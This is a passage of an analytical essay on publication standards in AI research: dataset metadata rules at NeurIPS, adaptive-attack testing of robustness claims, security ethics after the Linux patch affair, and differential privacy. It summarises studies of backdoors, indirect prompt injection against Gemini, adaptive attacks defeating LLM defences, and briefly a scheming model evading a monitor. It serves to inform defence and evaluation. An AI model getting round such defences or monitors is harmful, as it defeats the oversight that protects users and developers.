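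There is some evidence that sharing code makes results easier to verify. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) reproduced 86% of studies that shared both code and data (6 of 7), but only 33% of those that shared data alone (5 of 15). These samples are small, and careful researchers may also be more willing to share. Coakley and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to run the code from 601 computer science papers, which succeeded for only 48.3%. Their own count would still treat a broken or partial program as open code.

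### Compulsory metadata for datasets

NeurIPS opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. According to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), the conference first encouraged authors to write datasheets, which describe how a dataset was made and what it is for, and began requiring a valid licence in 2022. Authors wrote most of this documentation in their own format, so reviewers had to read it to find out what was missing.

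*Croissant* (2024) introduced a standard format for describing datasets that programs can read. The track only recommended Croissant files that year, but made them compulsory in 2025. Each file gives the dataset's name, licence and web address, lists its files, and specifies what each column contains. A program can use it to load the data, which exposes broken links and missing files.

In its retrospective on the 2025 round, NeurIPS reports that most accepted papers had the required metadata. Initial submissions had more gaps: 11.9% lacked licence information, 4.9% lacked a description and 3.5% lacked a web address.

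Compliance was easy for most authors because more than 80% of accepted papers used a few popular hosting platforms, such as Hugging Face and Kaggle, which generate the basic file automatically. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that writing one by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes.

Croissant also has Responsible AI fields for information such as how the data was collected, its biases and any sensitive content. These were optional in 2025, and very few authors completed them. Authors had to write these fields themselves, unlike the basic ones, so it is unclear from the 2025 round whether they were skipped because they were optional or because they took more work.

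Many authors evidently discussed these subjects in the paper but left the fields in the file empty. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) examined 232 papers from the track's first three years. About 65% discussed limits on how far the data generalises and 58% discussed social concerns, compared with 8% and 12% of papers in journals devoted to datasets.

Copying a dataset's documentation from the paper to the hosting platform matters because people often find the dataset there and never read the paper. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) assessed the documentation of 100 popular datasets on such platforms. Instructions for using the data were the most common information. Most of the documentation contained very little about how the data came about or who would maintain it, which people need to know to judge whether a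 dataset is safe to use.

### What authors and reviewers thought of the 2025 rules

After the 2025 decisions, NeurIPS surveyed people who had taken part in the track, and 851 authors and 155 reviewers replied. Most were positive:

| Group | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Hosting the dataset went smoothly | 82% |
| Authors | The hosting and metadata rules were effective in improving quality | 63% |
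| Authors | The rules led to fairer or more thorough reviews | 58% |
| Reviewers | The dataset was easy to access | 77% |
| Reviewers | The automated metadata report was useful | 69% |
| Reviewers | They did not inspect the dataset directly | 11% |

The answers are most reliable about what authors experienced directly. Authors know whether an upload failed, and the 16% who had difficulties described very large datasets and limits on upload speed. Authors are less able to judge whether the rules made reviews fairer, because they saw only their own reviews and cannot know what the old rules would have produced. They also answered after learning whether NeurIPS had accepted their papers, which may have influenced their opinions.

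Only about 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers replied, and they were probably more conscientious than average. Of those who replied, 11% judged a dataset paper without directly inspecting the dataset, so the share among all reviewers is probably higher. Easy access lets reviewers find problems in the data, but some will still rely on the paper.

### The Responsible AI fields in 2026

For 2026 the track widened its scope and took the name Evaluations and Datasets. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, announced that every dataset submission must complete a minimal set of Responsible AI fields. In its hosting guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) lists what they cover:

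- the data's limitations and known biases
- personal or sensitive information
- uses for which the authors have evidence that the data is valid
- effects on society, including possible misuse
- whether any of the data is synthetic
- source datasets, and how people or programs collected, labelled and processed the data

This standard applies only to authors who contribute a new dataset. The same track has a similar rule for code. Its call for papers requires code if the main contribution is something reusable that runs, such as a software tool (NeurIPS, 2026). Other authors may leave code out, but they have to explain why, and reviewers judge whether they can assess the paper without it.

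NeurIPS checks the metadata in two stages. Before submitting, authors can use the *Croissant Validator for NeurIPS* to test whether the file format is valid, all the required Responsible AI fields are present and the data loads. According to its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) desk-rejected submissions that clearly failed to provide a valid file. Reviewers of the remaining papers received an automated report and had to judge whether the authors had adequately documented limitations, biases and social impact. They reported empty or placeholder text to the area chair, and NeurIPS could desk-reject the paper.

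NeurIPS does not seem to have published results from the 2026 round yet. The reviewing guidelines give no number of desk rejections, and the 8 November newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026) does not cover the subject. A high completion rate would not be very informative, because a paper with missing fields was unlikely to get through. It would be more useful to know how many authors wrote something specific to their dataset, and whether that information changed how other people used it.

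### Filled in, true and useful

A completed licence field proves little about whether a dataset can be used legally. A program can confirm that the field names a known licence, but not that the authors had the right to grant it. If they copied the data from websites without permission, the licence may be invalid. Even a valid licence might forbid the use that the paper recommends.

A dataset's description file can be valid even if some of its technical fields are wrong. Al Attrach and colleagues found that hosting platforms' automatic descriptions sometimes labelled numerical identifiers as text and left out the structure of medical recordings. They could detect such errors by comparing the description with the data. When they deliberately altered a dataset, for example by removing a file or renaming a column, the standard validation software detected the change.

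Reviewers have no such reference for checking fields about bias. An author can write that the data may contain biases, which is almost certainly true but doesn't help anyone address them. An author who never looked for biases can also truthfully write "no known biases". Both answers would pass a check for empty fields, so a reviewer has to recognise them as boilerplate.

Software can help check consistency. The assistant in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* compared authors' checklist answers with the paper. A similar tool could flag a bias that authors mention in the paper but leave out of the metadata. It could not find a bias that they had missed, because neither text would mention it.

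*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson et al., 2023) linked "yes" answers on the checklist to higher acceptance rates, but the link did not hold for papers that answered "yes" to every item. The study suggests that some of those answers were inaccurate. A conference that rewards completed checklists without checking a sample of the answers will probably get more inaccurate ones.

### Which safety questions could become checkable

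Some safety questions can be answered with a code link or a licence field, but for others a program can confirm only that the author wrote something.

| What authors would report | What a program could check | What would need expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on a named safety test, with and without the new method | Both scores are present, and shared code produces them | Whether the test measures an important danger |
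| How they released a model | The link works, and restricted files need a login | Whether the restrictions keep out dangerous users |
| Whether they warned a company about a weakness in its model | The report includes a date and a contact | Whether the company had enough time to fix it |
| How the method might affect future, more capable systems | The field contains text | Almost everything |

A named test would suit the two students with the cheaper training method, and anyone with their code and models could repeat the comparison. The result would be more informative than a paragraph of speculation, even though it would apply only to that test and to models of about that size, and would reveal little about safety if the test mainly measured general ability.

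It would also take more work than naming a chip. Most authors complied with the Croissant rule with the help of platforms that generated the file for them, and safety specialists could reduce the work here in a similar way. They could build a tool that runs the test and writes the result in a standard format, and maintain it as models change. Authors would not need to become safety experts, but somebody would have to pay for the computing time.

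A release decision is even easier to check, and NeurIPS already has rules for restricted datasets. NeurIPS (2026) allows authors to require credentials for access if this serves the public good, for example because the data contains sensitive medical information. The access process must be quick, open to a large section of the public and likely to last for many years. NeurIPS treats such restrictions as exceptional and may reject papers that misuse them.

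Reproducibility and safety can conflict. Reproducibility improves when more people can get the code and data, but a model that could help someone make a weapon may need to be withheld from most people. If a conference applied its usual access rules to such a model, it could increase the danger. It would need a separate rule under which authors describe the restriction and a few trusted reviewers get access to check the results.

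A file or link cannot establish whether a training method will make later systems more deceptive, or whether cheaper training will help careless developers more than careful ones. Requiring papers to address these questions would mostly bring back the free-text statements of 2020. But if the requirements leave them out, authors and reviewers may come to treat a good test score as proof that a method is safe. The main conferences already publish far more safety research that can be scored automatically than research on scheming or control, and a checkable standard could widen that gap.

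## Security: separate conferences and a rule for papers that claim robustness

A claim that a system withstands attack is harder to check than whether a dataset has a licence, because attackers can study the system and change what they do. Security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, mostly at their own conferences. One branch of security research grew within machine learning instead, and its researchers developed the standard that anyone who claims a model is robust should test it against an attacker who knows how it works.

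### Four security conferences and a branch inside machine learning

Security has four leading conferences: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the USENIX Security Symposium, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). IEEE S&P held its 42nd meeting in 2021, so security researchers had their own reviewers and standards long before they had much reason to think about neural networks.

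Adversarial machine learning, the branch of security that studies attacks on learning systems and defences against them, developed outside the field's own conferences. In 2014, researchers showed that altering an image too slightly for people to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. They called the altered image an adversarial example. Anyone who could train an image classifier could study the problem, and most of those people already submitted to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

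Research on backdoors gives an idea of how work divides between AI and security conferences. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and triggers later. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) lists papers from 2018 to 2025 that proposed defences against backdoors, with 133 from five AI conferences and 48 from the four security ones. Almost three-quarters of these papers therefore appeared at conferences that also publish new models.

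Workshops kept the two groups in touch. ACM held its eighteenth workshop on AI and security alongside CCS in October 2025, and the 2020 ICLR workshop *Towards Trustworthy ML* invited experts in machine learning, security, privacy and fairness. Papernot (2022), in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, called for papers for SaTML, a new specialist conference intended to help form a unified scientific community. SaTML first met in February 2023. The computer science database dblp lists meetings in Raleigh, Toronto and Copenhagen under *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)*, and IEEE announced a fourth for Munich in March 2026.

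SaTML is small. Its second meeting published 34 papers, according to *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024* (Wyllie, 2024). That same year, the five AI conferences that Abad and colleagues searched also published 34 papers on backdoor defences alone. SaTML gave specialists a place to meet, but the main conferences continued to publish security research.

The older security conferences accept only some of this work. In its 2026 call for papers, USENIX warned that it would desk-reject machine learning papers with no relevance to the wider study of secure systems. A paper on how well a model handles accidental noise is out of scope there because it involves no attacker.

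### Attackers who know the defence

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In a common threat model for image classifiers, the attacker knows everything about the network but can change each pixel's brightness by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps on a scale of 256. The attacker succeeds if the classifier gives the altered image the wrong label.

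The classifier's accuracy under attack is the share of test images that it labels correctly no matter which permitted change the attacker makes. Researchers can't try every change, so they run the strongest attacks they have and report the share that the classifier still labels correctly. This figure is only an upper limit on the true accuracy, because a better attack could lower it.

Reporting accuracy separately for each attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose that two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the test images. The classifier is 50% accurate against either attack alone, but an attacker who tries both on every image reduces its accuracy to zero. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) therefore recommends counting an image as safe only if every attack on it fails.

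Security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that attackers know how a system works, because designs tend to leak. A spam filter that blocks a list of known phrases does well on last year's spam, but spammers who have seen the list will change their wording. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies a particular defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Good results against older attacks don't show that a defence will withstand adaptive ones.

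### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers that ICLR accepted in 2018, each of which claimed to protect image classifiers from attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the nine defences made the standard attacks fail without removing the weakness that those attacks exploit. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly by tailoring their attacks to each defence.

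Athalye and colleagues kept to the threat model in each paper, so the defenders could not object that the attacker had used abilities the paper had ruled out. The two defences that held up had made more modest claims. Under attack, one network still labelled 47% of images correctly and the other 15%. They left out two defences with mathematical proofs, and one that claimed to stop only attackers who cannot see inside the network.

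The sample was only nine papers, but it included every accepted paper of this kind. The original researchers had tested their work. One team had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind, and the network's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The original team had probably worked hard to build the defence and had little reason to work as hard to break it.

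ICLR's reviewers missed these problems, but another main conference, ICML, published the correction later the same year. Four of the nine teams had released their complete code, which makes outside testing much easier.

### How the test became expected

The habit of attacking new defences came from security. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner published a study at S&P on how to evaluate a network's robustness, and another at the ACM's AI security workshop in which they got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The 2018 paper brought this approach to a general machine learning audience and recommended that any paper proposing a defence should state a realistic threat model, make a claim specific enough for others to test, and report an attempt at an adaptive attack. In 2019, Athalye, Carlini and others, including Papernot, who later co-chaired SaTML, wrote a longer guide to evaluating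 robustness.

Outside researchers continued to break published defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) mentions more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later analysis showed were ineffective. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts over fifty from top machine learning venues. The two totals draw on overlapping studies, so they shouldn't be added together, but either is reason enough for a reviewer to doubt a defence that only its inventors have attacked.

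The main conferences mostly leave this standard to reviewers. The NeurIPS checklist has no question about adaptive attacks, though a reviewer can reject a robustness claim for lack of evidence. USENIX wrote part of the standard into its 2026 call for papers, telling researchers who submit work on the security of machine learning to describe the attacker they have in mind, the parts of the system open to attack, and how general and practical the attack is.

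None of this affects papers that make no claim about security, so the two students would not have to attack their model if they claimed only that it costs less to train.

### How often authors follow the standard

Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the 183 backdoor defences they studied had considered an adaptive attacker. They write in their introduction that such tests almost never happen, which does not fit their own count. The share was about 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. With only 48 papers from security conferences, a gap of this size could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that security reviewers are stricter. They give no yearly figures for this, so we cannot tell whether the practice has become more common.

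A paper can also meet this standard with an easy test. Researchers evaluated more than 73% of the defences on one of two collections of very small images, and the five attacks they used most often all dated from 2021 or earlier. Abad and colleagues then reran about fifteen of the defences in over 3,000 experiments. On a large, realistic image collection, only one defence both stopped the attacks and left the model usable.

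Researchers who defend language models seem to have started again with weaker tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attackers got past all twelve recent defences it studied, with success rates above 90% for most, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The twelve were well-known defences rather than a random sample, so the result does not give a failure rate for the whole literature.

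Companies that build models have reached a similar conclusion about testing. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests defences for Google's Gemini models against instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page. Eight defences each faced three kinds of attack, both in an ordinary version and in an adaptive version tailored to the defence. The adaptive version did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations. The paper recommends making adaptive attacks a routine part of evaluation, but the ordinary version did better in the other eight combinations, so a careful tester should run both.

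### Why language models make the standard harder to apply

It is much harder to tell when a language model has failed than when an image classifier has, since everyone can agree that a wrong label is a failure. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; published by ICML in 2026) argues that problems in this area have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. "Harmful" text has no formal definition, so researchers often use a second language model to judge the answers. Some of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as harmful, even if it contains nothing useful to an attacker. A defence that works much like the judge can get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same harmful answers.

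Most of the limits on the attacker are gone too. A user can type anything, and someone with a copy of the model can retrain it. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may not be able to reproduce a result from a month earlier.

Rando and colleagues respond to several objections, including that the old problem of tiny changes to images was artificial and researchers have finally moved on to threats that matter, and that newer models are clearly harder to attack. They accept that the second may be true for average attacks but see little progress against the worst ones, which matter more as models become more capable. They want authors to say whether a paper documents a real vulnerability or studies a well-defined scientific problem, and reviewers to judge it accordingly. This is sensible because reviewers can then demand precision from scientific studies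 without rejecting reports of real vulnerabilities for lacking it.

Outside testing may also become rarer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicts that researchers will not break defences for language models the way they broke those for image models, because the attacks require more resources than most researchers have. Nasr and colleagues have since shown that such testing is still possible, but their team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Carlini co-wrote that study, the 2018 one and the paper by Rando and colleagues. The standard relies heavily on a few people who are willing and able to check other researchers' claims.

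A conference that asked every paper for a score on a named safety test would have the same problem. The students did not design their training method to resist anything, so a fixed set of dangerous requests could fairly test whether the method had weakened a model's refusals. But if acceptance depended on the score, authors would tune their methods to those requests and the test would gradually lose its value, so someone would have to keep writing new attacks. A claim that a monitor would catch a scheming model needs even more care, because the model itself is the informed attacker.

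### The deceptive Linux patches

Security researchers also have rules for their own conduct, since they can do damage by breaking things. Many of these rules come from the Menlo Report, a 2012 US Department of Homeland Security guide that adapted medical research ethics to computing. It has four principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm), justice, and respect for law and the public interest. The field's best-known recent dispute happened even though the report was already well known.

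In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into open-source software. They sent patches disguised as small repairs to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The developers did not know about the experiment. S&P accepted the paper describing it. According to the conference's statement, which Corbet (2021) quotes in *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper*, four reviewers gave the paper two "accept" and two "weak accept" scores, which put it in the top 5% of submissions.

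People outside the review process saw the problem more clearly. Linderud, Torres-Arias and colleagues, who work in security, wrote to ask the program committee to reconsider. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, called on his colleagues to stop accepting patches from the university. The researchers apologised in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) and explained that they had not asked permission because the developers would then have looked out for the patches. Two days later, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper and conceded that they had experimented on the kernel community without proper consent.

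None of the deliberately faulty code reached the main version of Linux, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. But the experiment wasted the developers' time and damaged their trust, as they had to go back through the university's earlier contributions. Warning everyone would have spoiled the experiment, but the researchers could have asked a few senior developers to approve it in advance and keep it secret from the rest.

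The reviewers' expertise in attacks did not qualify them to judge how research treats people. IEEE S&P (2021) responded with plans to address research ethics more generally, and the conference's calls for papers have provided for a research ethics committee since 2022. The Linux Foundation's advisers recommended working with researchers to write a guide to good practice, as LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* describes. Both responses came after the harm, but they could help prevent a repeat.

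### An ethics appendix that became optional

USENIX went further than S&P and tried an in-paper standard. Its *Announcement and Call for Papers* for 2025 introduced new ethics guidelines and gave authors an extra page to discuss ethics. For 2026, every submission had to include an ethics appendix of up to one page, and the chairs could desk-reject a paper if the appendix was missing or inadequate.

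The instructions were much more specific than those for the NeurIPS statements of 2020. Authors had to:

- list everyone whom the research or its publication might affect, including the research team
- explain which ethical principles they had considered
- describe the possible harms and what they had done to reduce them
- justify both the decision to do the research and the decision to publish it

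Approval from a university ethics board was not enough, because USENIX does not expect such boards to know computer security well. The guidelines also state that the right choice is sometimes to abandon a project or not publish it.

USENIX normally required researchers who found a vulnerability to report it to whoever could fix it as soon as they discovered it. If they had not done so before submitting the paper and could not give a convincing reason, USENIX could reject it. Researchers who deceived participants had to explain why the deception was necessary and generally had to tell them the truth afterwards.

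For 2027, USENIX made the ethics appendix optional but still strongly encourages it. USENIX gives no reason for the change, but it expects most papers to need little ethical analysis and wants authors and reviewers to save their effort for new or serious risks. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission and can recommend rejection. NeurIPS had earlier stopped requiring a separate text from everyone, but USENIX did so in a field where harm is a routine concern.

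USENIX kept a compulsory appendix on code and data. Authors must link to these materials or explain why they cannot share them, and a committee checks that the links in accepted papers still work.

### Whether safety would repeat cybersecurity's experience

Some people who want safety to stay within mainstream machine learning see cybersecurity as a warning. They say that most programmers build insecure software and a separate profession patches the worst holes later. If AI safety becomes its own field, they expect model builders to leave safety to that field in the same way.

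*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence on how security and AI venues differ. Zhang took 1,162 works cited in 16 review papers on the security and privacy of AI and sorted them into attacks and defences. Security venues had published 189 attacks and 90 defences, and AI venues had published 332 attacks and 297 defences.

| Conference | Subject | Attack papers per defence paper |
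|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |

In Zhang's counts, specialists mostly find faults and builders do more of the repairs, which gives the warning some support. But the vision conferences, whose attendees build systems, lean towards attacks more than most of the security conferences do. Zhang also counted only works that the 16 reviews cite, so the result depends on which topics those reviews cover. In the most lopsided review, on a particular type of attack, there were more than 34 attacks for every defence.

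Zhang offers other reasons for the imbalance. An attack paper has to show only one failure, while a defence has to withstand every attack. Companies also often keep their defences secret, so security may look worse in published work than it is in practice. Above all, the counts do not show whether AI developers neglect security, which would require comparing finished products.

Having more defences is also no proof of good protection. The defences that failed in 2018 all came from a main machine learning conference. Researchers there had tried to provide security themselves, and security specialists found that most of them had not succeeded. The critics might have found it harder to publish this result if they had belonged to the same small group as the defenders and had needed its approval. Security's separate venues let researchers develop attacks for their own sake, and those researchers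 had learned from the field's long experience to assume that attackers adapt.

The warning is more persuasive about timing. A specialist who tests a defence after publication can correct the literature, and a software company can usually send its customers an update. But AI safety is partly about harm that nobody could reverse. If a company releases a model for anyone to download, later fixes don't change the copies people already have. To prevent such harm, specialists have to test the model before its release, which requires the builders to give them access and wait for the results.

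## Privacy: a formal guarantee that mainstream papers could adopt

Security researchers' usual evidence that a defence works is that nobody has broken it yet. In 2006, privacy researchers proposed a stronger standard, now called differential privacy, which is defined precisely enough to prove a limit on what any attacker can learn, even with methods nobody has invented. It began in cryptography. The main machine learning conferences regularly publish work on it but do not ask ordinary papers to provide the guarantee.

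### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain disease. Someone who already knows every patient's diagnosis but one can work out the remaining diagnosis by subtraction, even though the hospital has released no names. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006) proposed adding random noise to such statistics and calculated how much is enough.

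The definition compares two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, which differ in one person's record. A partly random procedure, M, takes a dataset and publishes a result. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Differential privacy limits how much more likely one person's data can make any result. The number ε (epsilon) sets this limit, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. The original definition had no δ, but most work on neural networks includes it.

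One patient can change the hospital's count by at most one, so a little random noise is enough to hide whether any given patient is in the data. With ε = 1, the published count is off by one patient on average, regardless of how many patients the hospital has.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna is in a dataset, then sees a result published with ε = 1 and δ = 0. Including Anna's record can make that result at most e (about 2.72) times as likely. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds that she is in the dataset can rise from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, a probability of 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. An observer who started at 1% could reach at most 2.7%.

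Every further release uses more of what Dwork and colleagues call a "privacy budget". Two releases, each with ε = 1, add up to ε = 2, and the first observer's confidence could reach 88%.

The definition limits the worst case, which an average can hide. If a hospital with 10,000 patients published one random patient's full record, each patient would have only a 1 in 10,000 risk of exposure, but one of them would certainly lose their privacy. With δ = 0, the definition rules this out, because that exact record could not appear if the patient's data were different. To rule it out when δ is above zero, researchers try to keep δ below one divided by the number of records.

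Differential privacy does not stop anyone from learning about people in general. If a study links smoking to heart disease, an insurer can draw conclusions about a smoker who took part, but it could have drawn the same conclusions if she had stayed out.

### How to train a neural network privately

Neural networks can leak their training data too, and language models sometimes repeat passages from it word for word. The simplest protection would be to add noise to the finished model. But researchers generally cannot work out how much one example affected it, so they would have to assume the worst and add enough noise to ruin the model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, protected each step of training instead:

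1. Take a random sample of examples and compute a gradient for each one. The gradient is the change to the model that would most quickly reduce its error on that example.
2. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it if it is longer than a fixed limit. With a limit of 4, a gradient of length 12 shrinks to a third of its size.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to the limit, to mask the contribution of any single example.
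4. Update the model with the noisy average, and add the privacy loss from this step to a running total.

The resulting guarantee holds even if the attacker has the model's parameters, knows how the training worked and controls the rest of the training data.

Abadi and colleagues' main advance was a better method of adding up the privacy losses from each training step. In one of their examples, training takes 10,000 steps, each on about 1% of the data. The best earlier method gave ε = 9.34, and theirs gave 1.26. The noise and the model are the same in both cases, but the better proof lowers the proven limit on the observer's confidence from 99.99% to about 78%, ignoring the small δ.

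They tested the method on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with δ set to 1 in 100,000. The second column gives the highest confidence that an observer who starts at 50% could reach, again ignoring δ.

| ε | Observer's maximum confidence | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 98.3% | about 80% |
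| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | – | 70% |
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 90% | – |

Training with ε = 8 reduces accuracy on digits only slightly, but it guarantees very little protection. At ε = 0.5 the protection is substantial, but the network makes almost six times as many errors as it does without privacy. The ε values limit what the best possible attack could learn, and real attackers usually learn much less.

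The CIFAR-10 figures understate the accuracy lost to privacy. Abadi and colleagues pretrained part of the network on a similar dataset, which they treated as public, and trained only the rest privately. The 80% baseline also comes from training only that remaining part. Ordinary training of the whole network reached about 86%, and the best networks of the time reached about 96.5%.

Ten years later, strong privacy still substantially reduces accuracy for networks trained from scratch. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 56.4% as the best CIFAR-10 accuracy for the standard method at ε = 1. Its own method reaches 82.96% at the same ε but protects only the images, not their labels. Readers comparing values of ε therefore also have to check which data each one covers.

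### Privately trained language models

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the model as the largest openly available one of this kind. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The paper compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the older GPT-2.

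| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's team estimates that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Private training also takes a lot of computation, because each step has to average over many examples to reduce the effect of the noise. The team trained a small model on about 518,000 sequences per step for 100,000 steps, or some 53 trillion tokens, which is four times the size of the dataset.

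To test for memorisation, the team took about a million training passages, gave each model 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma reproduced none of the continuations, even approximately, while every Gemma model trained without the privacy guarantee reproduced some.

The guarantee covers sequences rather than people. Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For seven copies together, ε could be as high as 14, which leaves almost no formal protection. Someone whose details appear on hundreds of web pages has even less protection.

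Private training also seems to make models produce more unsupported claims. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained an existing model further on Wikipedia articles it had not seen, then asked it to write articles on the same topics. For topics in AI, the real article supported 37.7% of the model's claims after ordinary training, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before this training, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. The differences were smaller for science topics. A language model did the scoring, but human judges who compared ordinary training with ε = 16 also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

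Some of this loss is intended, since a private model should not learn a fact that appears in only one record. But the model makes up an answer instead of giving none. The loss is also large for such weak guarantees, as ε = 8 already allows an observer to go from 50% to 99.97% confidence.

Many researchers avoid most of the drawbacks of private training by starting with a public model and training privately only on the sensitive data they add. For example, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does this with a code-completion model. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2024), in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, object to calling such models private, because the original training data came from the web and had no protection. They add that the best public models are too large for most people to run themselves,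 so users may have to send their private data to a company, which could leave them with less privacy overall even though the guarantee itself is valid.

### From cryptography to the main conferences

VaultGemma combines work from several research communities, as its paper's references show:

| Part of the method | Where the work appeared | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of differential privacy | Theory of Cryptography Conference, 2006 | Cryptography |
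| Private training | CCS, 2016 | Security |
| Tool for adding up the privacy loss | PETS, 2022 | Privacy |
| Method of sampling training examples | NeurIPS, 2024 | Machine learning |
| Predictions of how private models improve with size and computation | ICML, 2025 | Machine learning |

PETS, the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium, is the privacy community's own meeting. The move was less orderly than it looks in the table. ICLR published a method for training language models privately in 2018, four years before the PETS paper, and specialists kept their own venues after the main conferences began to accept their work. The last paper in the table, *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* by McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), studies how to get the best model from a given amount of computation, a typical machine learning problem.

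A shared measure probably made this easier. *Towards a Privacy Research Roadmap for the Computing Community* (2016) explains that a precise definition separates the question of whether a method satisfies the definition from the question of whether the definition suits the purpose. A machine learning reviewer can check the first from the proof without being an expert on how people misuse medical records. Researchers who know little about privacy can also try to improve accuracy at a fixed ε, as they would any other score.

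Papernot makes a similar point about cryptography in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018). He writes that the field progressed a lot once it had formally defined what an attacker wants and can do, and he cites differential privacy as a good example for machine learning.

But the history of one definition is not enough to show that the measure caused the spread. Companies also had practical reasons to want private training, and Google employed most of the people behind the 2016 method. AI safety has grown quickly at the main conferences without a common measure. A measure may matter less for getting papers accepted than for judging whether the papers collectively make progress.

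### An accepted topic, but not a requirement

The main conferences routinely publish privacy research, but their papers do not normally include privacy guarantees. A paper that claims differential privacy has to state ε, because the claim means nothing without it. Reviewers can enforce this conditional standard without a special rule. NeurIPS mentions privacy in its Code of Ethics but does not ask for an ε in papers that don't claim differential privacy.

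Nobody seems to have counted how many ordinary papers give a guarantee anyway. The share must be very small for language models. If the largest open model with full private training had a billion parameters in late 2025, papers that used larger open models could not guarantee privacy for all the training data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) still used VaultGemma as its example of a privately pretrained model.

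An obvious reason is that a compulsory guarantee could easily use up more than the 30% of computation that the two students' training method saves, while making their model worse. A universal rule would also be pointless for many papers, such as one on weather prediction that uses no patient data. So even a requirement that reviewers can check precisely may be a bad one to impose on every paper.

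### Whether AI safety has a comparable definition

AI safety has no agreed equivalent of ε. In *OpenAI!*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson announced that he would spend a year on the theory of alignment, asked what his field could contribute to a principled understanding of the problem, and said he did not know. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) points out that technical and policy communities often use even the words "safety" and "security" interchangeably.

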